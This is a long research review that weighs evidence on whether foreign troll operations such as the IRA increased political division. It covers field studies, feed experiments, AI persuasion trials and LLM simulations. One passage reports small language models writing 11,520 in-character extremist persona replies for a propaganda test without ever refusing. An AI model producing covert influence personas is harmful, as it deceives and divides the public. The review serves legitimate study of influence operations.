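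Some Chinese operators seem to have posted on both sides of American arguments recently, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule about Russia and China. To test one, researchers would have to classify posts as Linvill and colleagues did for the IRA's 2016 tweets, using the same method for Russian and Chinese posts from the same years.

### Other reasons to post on both sides

The same problem arises with any two-sided operation. The table lists the main explanations for such an operation, the evidence that would support each, and what the IRA's record contains.

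| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the IRA's record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Attacks on outsiders in every camp, including on subjects that help no candidate | Hostile posts in both camps, and tweets on both sides of the vaccine debate |
| Helping one candidate | Encouragement to vote in one camp and discouragement in the other | Support for Trump on the right, calls to stay at home for Black audiences |
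| Building an audience | Harmless posts first, then the same message to every camp | Many harmless posts, and one line on Syria for all audiences |
| Hedging between possible winners | Friendly posts about each likely winner | A few posts in favour of Clinton, and far more against her |
| Serving several clients | Contracts, or unrelated causes with separate budgets | A few unexplained ads, but no known contracts |
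| Earning money | Income that covers the costs, and topics that follow the income | Merchandise and paid promotions, but far too little income |

Hedging is the easiest aim to rule out for the IRA. Clinton led in the polls for most of the campaign, so a government that wanted to be on good terms with the winner would have been polite about her. The agency instead prepared its right-wing readers to believe, if she won, that she had stolen the election. On the Libyan pages, by contrast, Prigozhin's staff promoted two possible rulers.

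The idea that the agency posted divisive material to build an audience is harder to dismiss. DiResta and colleagues found two themes that the agency presented almost identically to Black, left-wing and right-wing readers: distrust of the mainstream media, and the Russian government's position on Syria. If an operator sends every camp the same message, its divisive posts may partly be a way to attract readers for that message. But the agency posted far more about American identity and grievances than about Syria, so this motive can't explain most of its work.

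The agency may have had other clients too. Google's records include ads about voting in a Kenyan election, ads asking Canadians to donate to Justin Trudeau's campaign, and a $666 campaign aimed at residents of Johns Creek, a town in Georgia. Howard and colleagues say Google provided too little context to explain them. Linvill and Warren also found six accounts that sold diets, payday loans or essay-writing services. Because they were studying political messaging, they sensibly removed these accounts before sorting the rest, so their five types can't show how much of the agency's work was commercial.

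#### Money

The IRA earned some money from its personas. It sold T-shirts and other goods, and the 2018 indictment alleges that it typically charged American merchants $25 to $50 for a promotional post. But the American project probably cost at least $170,000 a month. To cover that at $50 each, the agency would have had to sell 3,400 posts a month, about two-thirds of the roughly 5,000 it published monthly on Facebook and Instagram combined in 2016. The shops may also have had another use, since DiResta and colleagues point out that the IRA could use them to collect customers' names and addresses and identify its most committed followers.

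Smaller operators can be motivated by money alone. In November 2025, X (formerly Twitter) began showing the country where an account was based. According to its labels, a number of popular accounts that posed as American supporters of Trump were based in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh, and some that posed as his opponents were also based abroad. X pays popular users according to the engagement their posts attract, so someone with no interest in American politics can earn money by pretending to be angry about it.

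The labels don't show why anyone ran these accounts. They can be wrong about the country, because people travel or hide their location with a virtual private network, and even a correct label doesn't identify the owner. An account in Lagos could be run by people a government hired, or by a Nigerian who sincerely admires Trump. There is also no good reason to think that the same people ran the accounts on both sides. If many separate owners each chased the audience that paid best, their posts alone would look much like a two-sided operation.

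X's payment records would be better evidence, especially if they showed one owner collecting money from accounts on opposing sides, or owners changing sides when the income fell. Even then, the aims of making money and dividing people would be hard to separate in practice, because an owner who only wants the income will still publish insults if insults earn the most.

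## Field studies of whether people became more divided

An operator's posts can show what the operator wanted, but not whether people who read them came to dislike their neighbours more. The most direct test would be to send troll-style posts to randomly chosen people on a real platform, but Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) reject this as highly unethical in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*. Researchers have instead compared people or conversations that the IRA reached with others that it didn't. These comparisons can mislead because the IRA's readers were not a random selection of Americans.

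### Following people

In October 2017 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, and asked them the same questions a month later. Twitter gave Bail and colleagues the identities of 4,256 IRA accounts, so they could see which respondents had contact with one between the surveys. Contact included following one of these accounts, liking or retweeting its tweets, and following somebody who mentioned it.

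The researchers looked for changes in six outcomes. Two measured hostility, using a feeling thermometer for the other party and questions about working with its members or having one marry into the family. Two measured ideology. The last two came from Twitter data and were the number of political accounts people followed and the share of those accounts on their own side. Contact with trolls had no significant effect on any of the six.

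This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bail and colleagues left out people who had met a troll before the first survey, and only 44 of the rest met one during the month. Their comparisons over a longer period, February 2016 to April 2018, included more people but only one outcome, a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. The table gives a rough estimate of the smallest effect each comparison would detect four times out of five, using the standard formula for a difference between two groups.

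| Comparison | People in contact with trolls | Others | Smallest effect likely to show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, six outcomes | 44 | 1,106 | 0.43 standard deviations |
| Longer period, at least one contact | 213 | 1,017 | 0.21 |
| Longer period, at least two contacts | 110 | 1,120 | 0.28 |
| Longer period, at least three contacts | 67 | 1,163 | 0.35 |

If changes in people's thermometer ratings between the two surveys had a standard deviation of 15 degrees, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations would be about 6 degrees. Americans' average rating of the other party fell by 27 degrees between 1978 and 2024, or about 6 degrees a decade. The study was therefore likely to detect an effect only if the trolls lowered ratings in a month by about as much as they fell in a typical decade. It is good evidence against an effect that large, but little evidence against smaller ones.

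Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls failed because they mostly reached people who were already polarized. The people most likely to have encountered a troll before the first survey were those who mainly followed political accounts on their own side. This is plausible, but the study can't test it well, because differences between kinds of people are even harder to detect with 44 cases. A simpler explanation is that trolls were a tiny part of these people's online activity. Even among people who had interacted with trolls, only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets involved them.

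Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues studied the 2016 US election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). YouGov surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these users followed and searched them for posts by foreign operations. They counted a post as an exposure if it would have appeared in a user's feed, but they couldn't tell whether the user had read it.

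The study found about 787,000 exposures, 86% of them to Russian posts. About 15 people, or 1% of the respondents, received 70% of the Russian posts, more than 100 a day each. The least exposed 90% together received 2%, or about ten posts each over the whole campaign. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

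Most of the Russian posts arrived because an ordinary user had retweeted them. This is a problem for Bail and colleagues, who couldn't count such retweets because Twitter had deleted them along with the originals. Some of the people they classed as having had no contact had probably seen the agency's posts, which would make the two groups look more alike. (Their own checks suggested that the missing retweets would not change the results.)

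Eady and colleagues tested whether exposure was associated with changes in people's views on eight issues, their general ideology, and how far apart they placed Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton on the same nine scales. They found no meaningful relationship. They also used equivalence tests to check whether they could rule out a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations, and they could for 17 of the 18 outcomes.

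On voting, the best estimate is that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. This estimate applies to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. The upper end of the interval is almost the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but an effect of that size among Twitter users would have moved the total vote by only about 0.16 points, assuming they voted at the same rate as everyone else and nobody else was affected.

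None of this shows what heavy exposure does to a person, since only about 15 people in the sample had it. Eady and colleagues also use "polarization" to mean the perceived distance between the candidates, not dislike of the other party. Their study could detect fairly small effects, but only the other study measured hostility, and it could detect only large effects.

### Following conversations

Gallacher and Heerdink measured discussions instead of people, and their results suggest the opposite. They started with about 17.3 million tweets that used Black Lives Matter hashtags between January 2016 and March 2017. By the time they downloaded the tweets in November 2018, 45% had disappeared, including all of the IRA's own. Their findings therefore describe the behaviour of other users.

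For each day, they placed users along a line according to which popular tweets each user had retweeted. On most days, supporters of the movement were at one end and opponents at the other. They then measured how clearly users split into two groups, and checked whether the split grew after the agency had been busy.

The agency's activity weakly predicted later polarization, with the strongest correlation, 0.16, between its tweets over a week and average polarization over the following six days. A correlation of that size would account for about 2.4% of the variation in polarization. The correlation was not significant when only one to four days of activity were counted. Between two or three days of activity and the next 20 days of polarization, it was about −0.10, but the test could detect only positive correlations.

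They also report that 8 of the 10 most polarized days came within ten days of a spike in the agency's activity. There were 16 spikes in about 415 days, so as many as 39% of all days were that close to one, and we might expect up to four of the 10 by chance. Eight is well above that, but a common cause could explain it. A police shooting, for example, would set Americans arguing for days and also give the agency's staff something to post about.

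A better design would use changes in trolling that have nothing to do with American news. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* does this by using holidays in St Petersburg, which don't depend on what American police do. Its outcome is the odds on who would win, which don't measure division, but researchers could apply the same method to the Black Lives Matter conversation. The paper also describes a working paper that found changes in the frequency and tone of people's tweets after IRA accounts contacted them. The working paper describes those findings as correlational.

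Gallacher and Heerdink's second dataset came from Reddit, which is divided into forums by subject and had left the agency's posts online. In 11 forums, they compared threads the agency had started with threads ordinary users had started. Software rated each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how rude or disrespectful it was. The agency's threads averaged 0.48 and the others 0.47.

That difference is small enough that the agency's own posts could explain it. The averages appear to include the opening posts, which made up about 7% of the text items in the agency's threads. If those posts averaged 0.61 and everything else averaged the usual 0.47, the overall average would rise to 0.48. The agency also chose its subjects, and a thread about police violence probably attracts angrier replies than most, whoever starts it.

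The paper's strongest analysis covers threads that ordinary users started and the agency joined later. Gallacher and Heerdink used the earlier comments, together with threads the agency never entered, to predict how each discussion would have continued without the agency. Over the next 25 comments, toxicity was 3% higher than predicted in political forums, and attacks on people's identity were 10% higher than predicted in forums for jokes and animal pictures. Neither effect was detectable over 100 comments.

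But Gallacher and Heerdink made 18 such comparisons and only four were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. One of the four was an improvement, with comments in the non-political forums briefly showing more complex reasoning. There is reasonable evidence that a troll can make the next few replies nastier, but it falls well short of supporting their conclusion that the agency was likely to increase the distance between social groups.

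### Why people and conversations can give different answers

A conversation can become more polarized without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose 100 people post in a forum, and on a scale from −1 to +1, thirty are at −1, forty are at 0 and thirty are at +1. The variance of their opinions is 0.6. If 20 of the moderates get tired of the insults and stop posting, the variance among the remaining 80 people is 60/80 = 0.75. The conversation is 25% more polarized by this measure, but a survey of all 100 people would find no change in their opinions.

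The measures also weight people differently. Someone who posts 50 times a day counts 50 times in an average of comments, but only once in a survey. A survey taken a month later will also miss a quarrel that lasted an afternoon.

The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The agency may have made some discussions briefly worse without changing what most participants thought of the other party. That would still be harmful if people judge their opponents by what they read online, because readers of those discussions would think worse of the other side than its members deserve. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers what they believe about ordinary members of the other party. Bail and colleagues instead asked how people felt about the other party, and Eady and colleagues asked where people placed the candidates.

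### What the comparisons miss

All the survey comparisons are valid only if the agency affected only the people it reached. If it made American politics nastier for everybody, hostility would rise equally in both groups and the comparisons would miss the effect. This could happen if journalists quoted a persona or a politician responded to one. Bail and colleagues say they can't determine whether trolls influenced candidates or the media.

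Surveys are also nearly useless for detecting rare events. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans may have received a Russian post on Twitter during the campaign. If one in a million of them had become willing to attack somebody, that would be 32 people, and the chance that the study's sample included even one of them would be about one in a thousand. A national sample would almost certainly also miss the dozens of people involved in the Houston rallies.

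Both surveys cover only Twitter in the United States. Facebook said that 126 million people might have seen Russian posts on its platform over two years, and nobody has published a comparable before-and-after study of those users' attitudes.

### Perception hacking

The harm that Rid attributes to exaggerated fear of foreign operators is called perception hacking. Eady and colleagues write that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful".

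They suggest that doubts about the legitimacy of Trump's 2016 victory may be related to Americans' willingness to believe claims of voter fraud in 2020. This is possible, but it was mainly Democrats who doubted the first result and Republicans who rejected the second. Democrats' doubts would have had to affect Republicans somehow, for example by making it seem normal to question an election. The survey can't show whether that happened. Researchers can test part of the idea more directly with experiments in which they tell people about foreign interference.

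Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, between 7 and 11 October 2026. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent among supporters of Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. This supposed silence led many people to believe that there had been a vast operation. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* counts 6.3 million views for six of the most widely shared posts.

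The chart that people cited most often was real, but it tracked visits to websites by automated programs on Yandex's network. By 11 October, those visits had dropped to 0.4% of their recent high. Most of them come from the program that indexes pages for Yandex's search engine, and that program stops whenever Yandex goes offline. One popular version put Reform UK's logo beside the chart, which contained no data about the party.

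A Czech member of the European Parliament shared a chart, with no named source, that showed AfD activity falling by 56%, and *Le Parisien* repeated the claim the next day. Graphika, a company that maps online communities, checked the claims against its own data. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. The Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% in the preceding weeks. Graphika found the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities.

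This is convincing evidence against a mass disappearance. It doesn't show that every account in these communities was genuine, because normal variation would hide a handful of silenced accounts, and Russian operators may not have needed Yandex's data centres. In *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, Holnburger (2026) also finds the viral charts misleading but allows that the strikes could still have consequences.

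According to *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026), Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was among those who promoted the story that Russian trolls had gone silent. Much of the apparent confirmation came from people who said that social media felt more pleasant. They may have been sincere, but someone who has just read that the trolls are gone is likely to notice fewer of them.

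People who believed the story had reason to think that many of their online opponents had never been real. That could make them angrier at a movement they thought Russia had propped up, or less angry at their actual neighbours. Nobody seems to have measured which happened. The episode is good evidence that belief in a vast operation can spread widely with very little support, but it is not good evidence that this belief divides people.

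Bail and colleagues relied on account identities that Twitter chose to give them. Without similar help, it would be hard to repeat their study on an operation running today, and DiResta warns that researchers' access to platform data is shrinking.

### Political talk after ChatGPT

Language models could also change how people argue when no operator is involved. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, examined 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. If the change around 30 November was larger than the year before, they attributed the difference to ChatGPT.

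Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After ChatGPT's launch, commenters they had classed as liberal moved 0.003 further left, relative to the year before, and conservatives moved 0.003 further right. Hostility fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504, and toxicity by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173. They conclude that ChatGPT increased ideological polarization and reduced affective polarization.

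The study's analysis of ideology has a serious flaw because it classed commenters as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Some commenters will have looked unusually liberal in those months by chance, and would drift back toward their normal level afterwards even if nothing had happened.

Suppose a group of liberal authors normally averages −0.010, but scored −0.013 in the months used to classify them. In the first year they appear to move from −0.013 to −0.010, a change of +0.003. In the second year they stay at −0.010. The method subtracts the first change from the second and reports a shift of −0.003, although nobody became more liberal. For conservatives, the same error produces a false shift in the conservative direction.

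This error would also produce several of the paper's other results. It would make the shift largest among people who rarely comment, because their averages depend most on chance. Wang and colleagues found that the shift was about four times larger among less active liberals. The error would also make the shift small among centrists and immediate after 30 November, and the study found both. If the tool had caused the shift, it would presumably have appeared more gradually, because people take time to adopt a new tool.

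Wang and colleagues tested other explanations by rerunning their analysis with the launch date set three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no similar rise in polarization. This helps to rule out the midterm elections of 8 November 2022 as the cause. But it does little to address the classification problem, which would make authors look less extreme after November 2021. The researchers could avoid that problem by classifying authors using only their comments from June to August.

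The researchers didn't sort authors by hostility, so the fall in hostility needs a different explanation. But everyone in the forum gained access to ChatGPT on the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and anything else that calmed the forum that winter would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Comments that the researchers classed as human-written also became more civil. They interpret this as people adapting to politer surroundings, but we would also expect it if something other than ChatGPT had calmed the forum.

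The study's method of identifying machine-assisted comments is also unreliable. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although most of the study period came before ChatGPT's release. The study also measures rudeness, which is different from affective polarization. Among conservatives, hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals, so they seem to have become slightly politer to both sides without necessarily liking liberals more.

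The study therefore can't support a causal claim about either kind of polarization. Even if its conclusions were right, they would apply to ordinary users, and presumably few of them were using ChatGPT to anger their opponents.

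## Randomised experiments and simulations

Bail and colleagues thought it would be unethical to send troll-style posts to randomly chosen people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment that is easier to defend, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited consenting X users and randomly assigned them to see more or fewer hostile political posts, using only posts already circulating on the platform. Because the assignment was random, users' own politics can't explain the results, as they might in the field studies.

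### Hostile posts in real feeds

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed whenever they opened X on a computer. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. By that standard, about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention was hostile.

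The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, one experiment moved hostile posts far down participants' feeds. The other added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed as they were. Both took place in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed them. The day after their experiment ended, participants rated people from the other party on a feeling thermometer.

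| Experiment | People | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth toward the other party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings about the other party. This comparison only indicates size, because the long-term change has lasted, while nobody measured these effects more than a day after the experiment. The emotional effects seem to have been brief. Anger rose or fell by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, depending on the experiment, but emotions did not differ significantly in the final survey.

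Both intervals only just exclude zero. With a margin of error that wide, the first experiment would have missed a true effect of 2 degrees about half the time, and studies this imprecise tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. But participants also rated the other party in short surveys inside the feed, and those ratings moved the same way, by +3.24 and −2.56 degrees, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Participants also didn't seem to guess what the researchers were doing, since about three-quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

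A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut, which is odd. The mismatch may be noise. It may also matter that all the added posts came from the participant's own side, which is also how the Internet Research Agency (IRA) usually worked.

This is good evidence that hostile posts can make people dislike the other party, and it doesn't conflict with the field studies. Bail and colleagues could probably have detected only a change of about 6 degrees, so they would have missed one of 2.5. People in the experiment also saw far more hostile posts. The extension added about five a day for the median user, or nearly 40 over the week. The least exposed 90% of the people Eady and colleagues followed received about ten Russian posts each in the whole 2016 campaign, and many of the agency's posts were harmless chatter. Even if the agency's posts had almost no effect, that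 could be because most people hardly ever saw one.

An operator would find it hard to match the extension's dose. Giving a million people five extra hostile posts a day for a week would take 35 million views, over five times the total Graphika counted for six viral posts about silent Russian bots. The extension also chose its posts from those X had already shown to somebody, and guaranteed that they appeared. A new persona has no guarantee that its posts will appear in people's feeds.

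Hostility may not help political posts draw engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with Freelon and Lokot's finding that the IRA tweets with the most replies mostly vilified opponents. But those tweets came from accounts that had already built up an audience, and replies are only one kind of engagement.

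### News of foreign interference

People may also become divided when they learn about an operation, even if they never saw its posts. *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (Tomz and Weeks, 2019) describes an experiment in which 2,948 American adults read about an imaginary 2024 presidential election. In one version, a foreign country (China, Turkey or Pakistan) stayed out of the election. In others, the country endorsed a candidate, or endorsed one and threatened consequences if that candidate lost. In the most serious versions, it gave money, spread true or false information, or hacked voting machines. The researchers randomly varied which party the country favoured, and the favoured candidate always won.

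When the country stayed out of the election, 5% of people disapproved of its behaviour. Disapproval was 35 points higher when it endorsed a candidate and 81 points higher when it spread lies. But people objected less if their own party benefited. Among Democrats, an endorsement of the Republican raised disapproval by 53 points, and an endorsement of the Democrat raised it by 26. When the country added a threat, the increases were 71 and 38 points.

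In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Tomz and Weeks found that Democrats' trust in the election and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when foreign endorsements or threats favoured the Republican, but hardly changed when they favoured the Democrat. Republicans reacted similarly when the roles were reversed. Tomz and Weeks conclude that interference can "divide and weaken an adversary" without provoking the demands for retaliation that usually follow a military attack.

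This supports part of Rid's argument, since people in the experiment lost faith in the election result after only reading about interference. It also fits Schultz's account of how Americans reacted to Russia's interference in 2016. But the experiment measured what people thought of the foreign country and the election, not what they thought of each other.

The parties also largely agreed about the worst conduct. If 86% of people disapprove of a country that spreads lies, most members of the party it helped must disapprove too. The parties differ more, relative to total disapproval, over endorsements, which are public and often legal. The experiment suggests that both parties would object to covert operations, though one would object more.

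None of the scenarios had a country helping both sides. If people object mainly when the other party gains, news that a country helped both sides should divide them less than news that it helped one, because neither party gets an obvious advantage. But politicians would argue about which side had gained more. Participants were also told as fact who had interfered and for whom, while voters usually hear competing accounts.

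### Chatbots that change minds

Most of the large experiments on AI and politics test whether a chatbot can persuade people to accept a particular view. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, people rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. In the average condition, the chatbot raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. Among the participants the researchers contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

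The most persuasive approach was to supply many facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Telling the model to concentrate on information raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. People who already preferred the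 chatbot's candidate moved only slightly further toward that candidate. The team also ran experiments in two other countries. In all three countries, voters moved toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Chatbots can now persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people talked to an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders in the first experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34%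 for the different groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

#### Why these trials measure conversion

The main results of all these trials are average agreement, candidate preference or donations, so they don't measure division. But the researchers also report how the effect varied with people's starting views, which gives some idea of how chatbots would affect the gap between two camps.

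Suppose people place themselves on a scale from 0 (certain to vote for Trump) to 100 (certain to vote for Harris). Trump's supporters average 10 and Harris's average 90. A chatbot arguing for one candidate moves that candidate's opponents by 4 points and supporters by 1, roughly the pattern in the American experiment.

| Which chatbot people talk to | Trump's camp | Harris's camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
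| None | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Everyone talks to the pro-Harris chatbot | 14 | 91 | 77 |
| Everyone talks to the other side's chatbot | 14 | 86 | 72 |
| Everyone talks to their own side's chatbot | 9 | 91 | 82 |

A persuasive chatbot that reaches everybody brings the camps closer together, even if it argues for only one side. The gap widens only if people talk to chatbots they already agree with, and then by only 2 points. Outside experiments, this is probably what happens most often, because people choose whom they listen to. The persuasion trials assign the chatbot at random, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people choose for themselves.

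A scale of voting preference would also miss much of the harm. Someone already certain to vote for Trump could come to think that Harris's voters are traitors without his score changing. Long, factual arguments worked best in these trials, but there is no good reason to assume they would also work best at creating that kind of hostility.

#### From the laboratory to a fake account

The participants in these trials differ from an operator's audience in ways that could make the real effects larger or smaller. People in the experiments about candidates knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A covert persona hides its purpose and the fact that it is a machine, so people might be less guarded. But the researchers paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many would keep up a demanding political conversation with an AI outside a survey.

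Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. Much of what influence operations publish is not conversation, and a persona that posts slogans would presumably be less persuasive than either the conversation or the message.

The 2026 trials also suggest that AI's advantage depends on the format. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared against debaters who had been coached for about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

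On a platform of short posts, then, a language model may be no more persuasive per post than a very good human writer. That could still be a large improvement for a troll farm, whose staff are not expert debaters. Ordinary people in these trials raised agreement by 4.7 points, about half as much as the coached debaters did.

### Chatbots that reduce hostility

Some experiments have used AI to improve political arguments, and these do measure how the two sides treat each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* describes an experiment in which people had divisive political conversations online, and some of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested other ways to word their messages. They could send a suggestion, edit their own message or leave it unchanged. The assistant improved the conversations and made people more willing to understand opposing views and to let others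 express them, both with their conversation partner and in politics generally. People who received more suggestions seemed to change more.

Two experiments from 2026, one by Kim and colleagues and the other reported in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, directly measured people's feelings toward the other party, and both found that AI could improve them.

These results count against the idea that talking about politics with an AI is divisive in itself. They are much weaker evidence about what a hostile operator could do, because the operator would give the AI different instructions. They may also give too favourable a picture of the technology, because an ethics board is more likely to approve an experiment that tries to make people like each other than one that tries to make them hate each other. Researchers therefore probably know more about the first kind. Piccardi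 and colleagues tested both kinds and found effects of about the same size.

Nearly all of the effects in Kim and colleagues' experiment had vanished after a month, whereas more than a third of the persuasive effect in the British trials remained. The studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison. But if people's feelings about the other party generally return to normal faster than their opinions on policy do, an operator who wanted lasting hostility would have to keep reaching the same people.

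### Personas without readers

A two-sided operation needs characters who stay convincing on both sides. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models small enough to run on people's own computers could sustain such characters. Olejnik defined eight personas, from far left to far right, and gave each a style and tone, such as "aggressive" and "sarcastic". Four models then replied in character to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind.

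Each model wrote two sets of replies, one in which the persona answered the original post and one in which it answered the comment that the original poster had chosen as the most convincing. The models wrote 11,520 replies in total and never refused.

Another language model then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the persona's style, tone and politics. The typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model did. Olejnik also counted how many replies from the four far-left and far-right personas were extreme, meaning that they expressed the ideology strongly and contained explicit signs of it. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of replies to the original post were extreme, as were 69% to 85% of replies to the winning comment.

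Olejnik interprets this as personas becoming more extreme when they face a counter-argument. If that is right, an automated persona could make a quarrel worse without being instructed to, because people argued back. But the winning comment was an argument against the original post, not against the persona, so a far-left persona might have been answering a comment consistent with its views. The rise could come partly from having another person's words to respond to, whatever those words were.

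The scoring is also open to doubt. No human rated any of the replies, and the judge was a version of one of the four models that wrote them. The judge doesn't seem to have favoured that model's replies, since they got the lowest scores for staying in character. But language models may share a crude stereotype of how far-right people talk, and the judge would then give high scores to replies that matched it. A real member of the group might spot the fake at once, as some readers of Wagner's pro-Gaddafi pages did.

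The instructions strongly affected how extreme the replies were. When answering the winning comment, the aggressive and sarcastic far-right persona was extreme in 94% to 97% of its replies, while the empathetic and analytical one was extreme in 37% to 67%. The models apparently did much of what Olejnik instructed, though they followed the instruction on length less closely. Replies were supposed to be about 300 characters long, but even in the better of the two sets, only 20% to 59% came within a fifth of that.

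Olejnik's experiment is fairly good evidence that small models can write for opposing camps without refusing or losing track of the discussion. It doesn't measure persuasion or hostility, because nobody outside the experiment read the replies.

### Models in place of people

Since experiments that might make people more hostile are hard to justify, some researchers use language models as the audience instead. These simulations are quick and harm nobody. They are useful for studying how AI agents interact, but they are weak evidence about how people would react.

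Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) show one of the problems in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*. They asked six small models to imagine being a typical, a left-leaning or a right-leaning social media user, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. The texts included 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine, half of which used techniques such as name-calling, slogans, loaded language or appeals to fear.

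| Imagined user | Plain tweets | Tweets with these techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The simulated left-leaning and right-leaning users were 0.08 points apart on the plain tweets and 1.02 points apart on the others. On extracts from news articles, the same techniques had a much smaller effect, widening the gap from 0.24 to 0.52. These figures may only show what the models associate with the words "left-leaning" and "right-leaning", rather than how strongly loaded language divides the public. No real conservatives took part, and they might dislike name-calling as much as anyone else.

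The answers also depended on which model played the audience. For plain tweets and a typical user, the models' average ratings ranged from about 2.5 to 3.2, a spread almost as large as the 0.81-point difference that the techniques made for the same imagined user. Antelmi and colleagues say that a stated endorsement doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Another problem is that models tend to give more uniform answers than people do, as Antelmi and colleagues note from earlier research. This matters more for studying division than for studying persuasion. Suppose the supporters of two parties average 40 and 60 on some issue, and opinions within each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. About 31% of the lower party's supporters are above the midpoint of 50. If a simulation gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of 5, only about 2% are above 50. The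 simulated parties hardly overlap, but a researcher who checked only the averages would think the simulation was accurate.

Simulations can also err in the other direction. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* found that its agents tended to drift toward neutral views, while the partisan instructions in Antelmi and colleagues' study moved the models' views further apart. A researcher could therefore make a simulated society look robust or fragile by changing how firmly the instructions tell the agents to hold their views. Simulated voters also have no neighbours or in-laws from the other party, and contact with such people may be what stops real voters from believing the worst about that party.

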